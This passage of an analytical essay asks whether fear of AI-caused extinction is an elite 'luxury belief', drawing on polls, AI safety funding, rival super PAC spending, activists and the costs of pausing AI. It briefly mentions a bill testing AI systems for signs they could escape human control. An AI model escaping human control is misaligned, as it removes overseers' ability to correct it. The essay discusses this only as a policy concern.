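The two AIPI results come from the same respondents, 63% of whom would take a ban over nothing, while only 21% preferred a ban to strict rules. Quoting only one of these figures misleads people, whether a campaigner quotes the 63% or an accelerationist quotes the 21%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

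The accusers are right, then, that the strong belief is much less common than vague concern, but it is still too common to belong only to the rich. Even if every voter in the top tenth by income thought extinction likely, they would account for only 10 of the 27 percentage points in The Argument's poll, and about 19% of the remaining voters would have to think so too. The belief could still be more common among the rich. To find out, a pollster would have to publish how likely people at each income level think extinction is, with enough rich respondents to keep the margin of error small.

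One could also reply that ticking "likely" in a survey takes little thought or conviction, whereas people in the AI safety movement have studied the question and firmly believe their answer. Their views are certainly far from the average. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He and the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated, surveyed the audience before and after, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

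About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event, which Kestin and Soares count as 50%, to the 60–80% band afterwards, or 70%. But 61% of them gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 50% median before Soares spoke is more striking than the change. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question, though it didn't assume that companies would be unimpeded.

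These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about AI doom, and almost half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. Before the talk, 93% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in the 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The talk was open to the public, and only 25 of the 89 were students, academics or university staff. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the answers of those 25 and the other 64. Interest in the subject probably explains the audience's views better than class does, and a critic who met only people like these would be badly misled about what the educated elite believes.

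### The populist right

Concern about AI also crosses party lines. In AIPI's poll, Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 56% to 24%. Some well-known politicians and commentators on the populist right, who claim to speak for ordinary people against elites, have also warned about AI, though they don't all fear the same thing.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Hinton and Prince Harry. The statement mentions human extinction, but also economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, so we can't tell from a signature alone which of these worried the signer.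 Bannon has spoken at length about jobs, telling Axios in 2025 that AI would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored bills on several of these fears:

- **Loss of control.** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced AI to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The tests would look for signs that a system could escape human control, which makes this the closest of his bills to AI doom. They would also cover dangers such as weaponisation by foreign adversaries.
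- **Children.** The GUARD Act, also with Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors.
- **Jobs.** A bill with the Democrat Mark Warner would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

Hawley also attacks corporate power and has described the AI revolution as a project that enriches a small elite at the expense of working people. His complaint resembles Andreessen's about the ivory tower, but the elite Hawley criticizes includes investors like Andreessen.

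Others on the right have concerns that are less related to AI doom. In June 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, turned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her objection was about unknown dangers and states' rights, and didn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. When Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed AI rules that December, he focused on children and the local costs of data centres.

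These examples make it hard to dismiss concern about AI as a fashion among progressives, but they are much weaker evidence about class. Bannon went to Harvard Business School and worked at Goldman Sachs, and Hawley went to Stanford and Yale Law School. By education they belong to the class Henderson wrote about, and a politician can gain status from a populist opinion just as a student can from a progressive one. The views of their audiences would be better evidence, but YouGov's figures for conservatives and AIPI's for Republicans combine rich and poor people.

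## Who funds and staffs AI safety, and who bears the costs

Critics who call concern about AI doom an elite cause have better evidence about the AI safety movement than about public opinion. A few very rich people fund much of the movement, and its researchers and protesters aren't very representative of the general population.

### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation researching how to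 make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Two other donors made their money in technology. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his money, expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is by far the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Finances* puts its spending at $46.2 million in 2025, up from about $17 million in its unaudited figures for 2024. The institute accepts no money from AI companies.

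Adding these sums together would be misleading. The Future of Life Institute spent $26.7 million on grants in 2025, so a total might count some money twice. Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, some covering several years.

Still, an organisation that loses Coefficient Giving's support has few comparable funders to approach. People who work in the field also help decide who gets funded. Tallinn relied on twelve evaluators in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names the nine who agreed to be identified. Two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

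This is evidence that a small elite has a lot of influence over AI safety, but it's poor evidence that the belief itself is a luxury. Coefficient Giving also funds global health programmes, and that doesn't mean only billionaires care about global health.

AI companies fund outside safety research too, though the best-documented joint effort is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn set up in 2023. That figure excludes the companies' spending on their own safety teams.

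### Campaign money

Leading the Future and Public First, two rival campaign networks, are fairer to compare with each other than with Coefficient Giving, whose $1 billion is for research grants, not attack ads. That sum is more than 26 times what the main super PAC network against strict AI regulation had spent on races as of shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

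Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The networks' announced fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other figures, which aren't final, come from election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

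| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total, including affiliated groups | Over $140 million (April) | Over $80 million (June) |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

Leading the Future is ahead on every row, by a factor ranging from about 1.6 to more than 6. The middle row probably exaggerates its lead, because each network has an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and Public First seems to depend more on its own.

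Four people gave $75 million of Leading the Future's $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The lead committee reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) that it received $25 million in the first three months of 2026, the same amount Andreessen and Horowitz together gave that February.

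Public First's best-known backer is also an AI company. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to the network's parent non-profit, on condition that none of it influences elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for public education can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic employees gave another $3.2 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from someone at OpenAI, whose president was funding the opposing side.

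Rich technologists therefore dominate both networks, so a critic can't count that against only one of them. Neither network was campaigning for a pause. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, with Public First spending more. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes.

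Neither side gained much from its spending. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) also counted the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs and found that most of the money spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

### Activists and the people who worry

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to oppose the race to build more powerful AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article adds that few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles. It also cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity as one of the community's main mistakes.

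A reporter's impression of one protest is weak evidence about a movement with members in many cities. There are also exceptions, such as John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, who is a television producer from Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Transformer's description resembles the complaint Kate Crawford made ten years earlier about affluent white men, and critics are probably right about the movement's general character.

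Their mistake comes when they conclude that most people who fear AI doom are like the activists. Quinnipiac's finding that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI threatening human survival implies about 100 million adults. Suppose 10,000 of them are activists, 90% of whom belong to some elite, and that only 10% of the other worried people do. The elite share of everyone who worries is then

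(10,000 × 0.9 + 99,990,000 × 0.1) / 100,000,000 = 10.008%

In an example with invented numbers of activists and elites, nine in ten activists belong to the elite, but only one in ten worried people does. Even if only 5 million people held a stronger version of the belief, just 10.2% of them would belong to the elite. As long as activists are a tiny minority of worried people, their backgrounds are almost no guide to everyone else's.

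A critic could answer that activists have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they write proposals and meet legislators while most worried people do neither. That's a reasonable complaint about who influences AI policy, but it applies equally to Andreessen, whose $25 million bought him more influence than almost any voter has.

### The standing of "doomers"

Some AI safety work is prestigious. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that TIME honoured Tallinn in 2026 for supporting research on AI safety and other existential risks. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to offer higher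 salaries to attract talented people. A young researcher could well gain status from a job at one of these groups, though Tsimerman already had high status.

Saying that AI will probably kill everyone may not bring status in Silicon Valley. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on its AI subcultures, said in a June 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi that accelerationists had turned "doomer" almost into a slur for people who want to slow or regulate AI, implying that they would have opposed the Industrial Revolution and stayed on the farm. The interview's written summary calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which is stronger than anything Sun is quoted as saying. According to the summary, people there gain status by founding disruptive companies with slogans about goals such as automating all human labour.

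Sun thinks the stigma keeps impressionable young people out of safety work, and she called "doomer" an extremely effective insult in Washington. Technical safety research is less stigmatized, partly because pioneers like Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. This is one reporter's account rather than a survey, but she spends her time in the circles where concern about AI doom should be most visible as a status symbol if the Bay Area elite treat it as one.

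If she is right, voicing fear of doom lowers a speaker's standing in much of Silicon Valley. In Samahita's signalling game, nobody there would then voice it for status, so the people who still do must have some other motive. Small groups such as the Berkeley rationalists may be an exception, since a high estimate of the risk could earn respect among them. The luxury-belief criticism may be right about those groups, but they are a small part of the educated elite.

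In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that opposing AI signals moral seriousness among academics and artists, and that people can gain still more status by criticizing it more loudly. But the criticisms they mean are that AI is unreliable, harms the environment and depends on stolen work. Someone who thinks chatbots can't get basic facts right is unlikely to expect them to take over the world. Kumar and colleagues also put extinction among the better arguments against AI, so they aren't describing fear of doom as the fashionable opinion.

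### What believers stand to lose

The third test concerns the costs of acting on the belief, in this case by pausing AI, rather than the costs of extinction, which would fall on every class. Believers could avoid some of the costs of a pause. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and a long pause would probably reduce the value of AI companies. He and Anthropic's employees might lose more money than a poor person could ever earn and still be rich. Henderson makes the same point with the example of burning $10 when you have $50. But money wouldn't protect them if a pause delayed the discovery of a cancer drug they needed.

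A few people have risked a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, so he kept them, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. Jacob Coxon also gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026.

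Such cases show that some believers are sincere, but not how many. Qureshi's introduction to the interview with Sun describes AI researchers who think their technology might kill everyone and build it anyway. They give up nothing for the belief and earn a good living from the technology they fear. That may be hypocrisy, but it doesn't fit Henderson's definition well, since they aren't pushing the costs of a slowdown onto anyone.

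### Who would pay for slowing AI?

Some argue that slowing AI would hurt poor people because they lack things it could provide. Someone without a good doctor or a private tutor would gain more from a cheap AI version than someone who already has both. Faster growth also matters more to a family that can't afford enough food.

Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion).

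Lost growth is harder to compare with extinction, but its size is easy to estimate. If AI raised a country's growth rate from 2% to 3%, a two-year delay would leave incomes about 2% lower than without the delay. That's $20 a year for someone who would have earned $1,000. If AI raised growth to 12%, the loss would be about 17%, or $170. But an AI that could raise growth that much would also be much more powerful, and so more like the systems the AI safety movement fears. People who expect delay to be very expensive therefore have more reason than others to take the danger seriously.

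Like the doctor's cigarette tax, a pause could thus do real harm to poor people and still leave them better off overall. That depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks it wouldn't lower the risk at all will conclude, as Andreessen does, that people would die for nothing.

All this, like Kumar and colleagues' charge of classism, assumes that the benefits reach poor people. Some AI safety money goes towards helping that happen. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving programme on AI, health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries.

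Rapid AI progress could also hurt workers. Sun asked researchers at the leading AI companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. These forecasts come from well-informed people, but they aren't evidence that the losses have happened. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes employers using the technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise their workers. Because he sought out people who had been affected, his interviews show how the harm happens but not how common it is.

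The first workers to lose out may also not be poor. Amodei has predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he's right, slowing AI would first protect office workers in rich countries, while people without doctors waited longer for cheap medical advice. This is probably the most uncomfortable version of the luxury belief charge for anyone who wants a slowdown mainly to save jobs. But many jobs dominated by women are not well paid, and Transformer cites a UN report that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high automation potential as those dominated by men.

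How much anyone loses also depends on what "slowing AI" means:

- **A pause** on training more powerful systems would leave today's models in use. A student with an AI tutor would keep it but wait longer for a better one.
- **A ban on superintelligence alone**, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, would still let companies build narrower tools for medicine and teaching.
- **Testing and reporting rules**, which are closer to what Public First campaigns for, might delay a release by weeks or months.

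Even the protesters outside Anthropic demanded that AI companies' chief executives commit to pausing only on the condition that everyone else does too. Andreessen's argument about deaths has some force against a long pause, but very little against a rule that companies test a model before selling it.

### Is AI optimism the real luxury?

Some critics of AI make the same charge against its enthusiasts. Collinsworth (2025), in *AI optimism is a class privilege*, argues that enthusiasts expect to benefit from AI rather than be harmed by it. In this account, they are senior enough to feel safe from layoffs, so they can enjoy a tool that saves them time while junior staff, illustrators and writers lose work. They also expect to live far from the data centres.

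Collinsworth, who writes code for a living, relies on argument and personal experience, not data. But American optimism about AI fits the four tests fairly well. The polls showed that richer Americans view AI more favourably. According to Sun, building disruptive AI brings status in Silicon Valley. Investors and senior staff can expect to do well even if many other people lose their jobs. If those losses come, poorer workers will have the least savings to live on. This last point is a prediction, as is the claim that a pause would deprive poor people of medicine.

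The argument is weaker in poorer countries, where people tend to fear AI less. A farmer in a village without a doctor may be optimistic about AI because she has little to lose, rather than because she is privileged.
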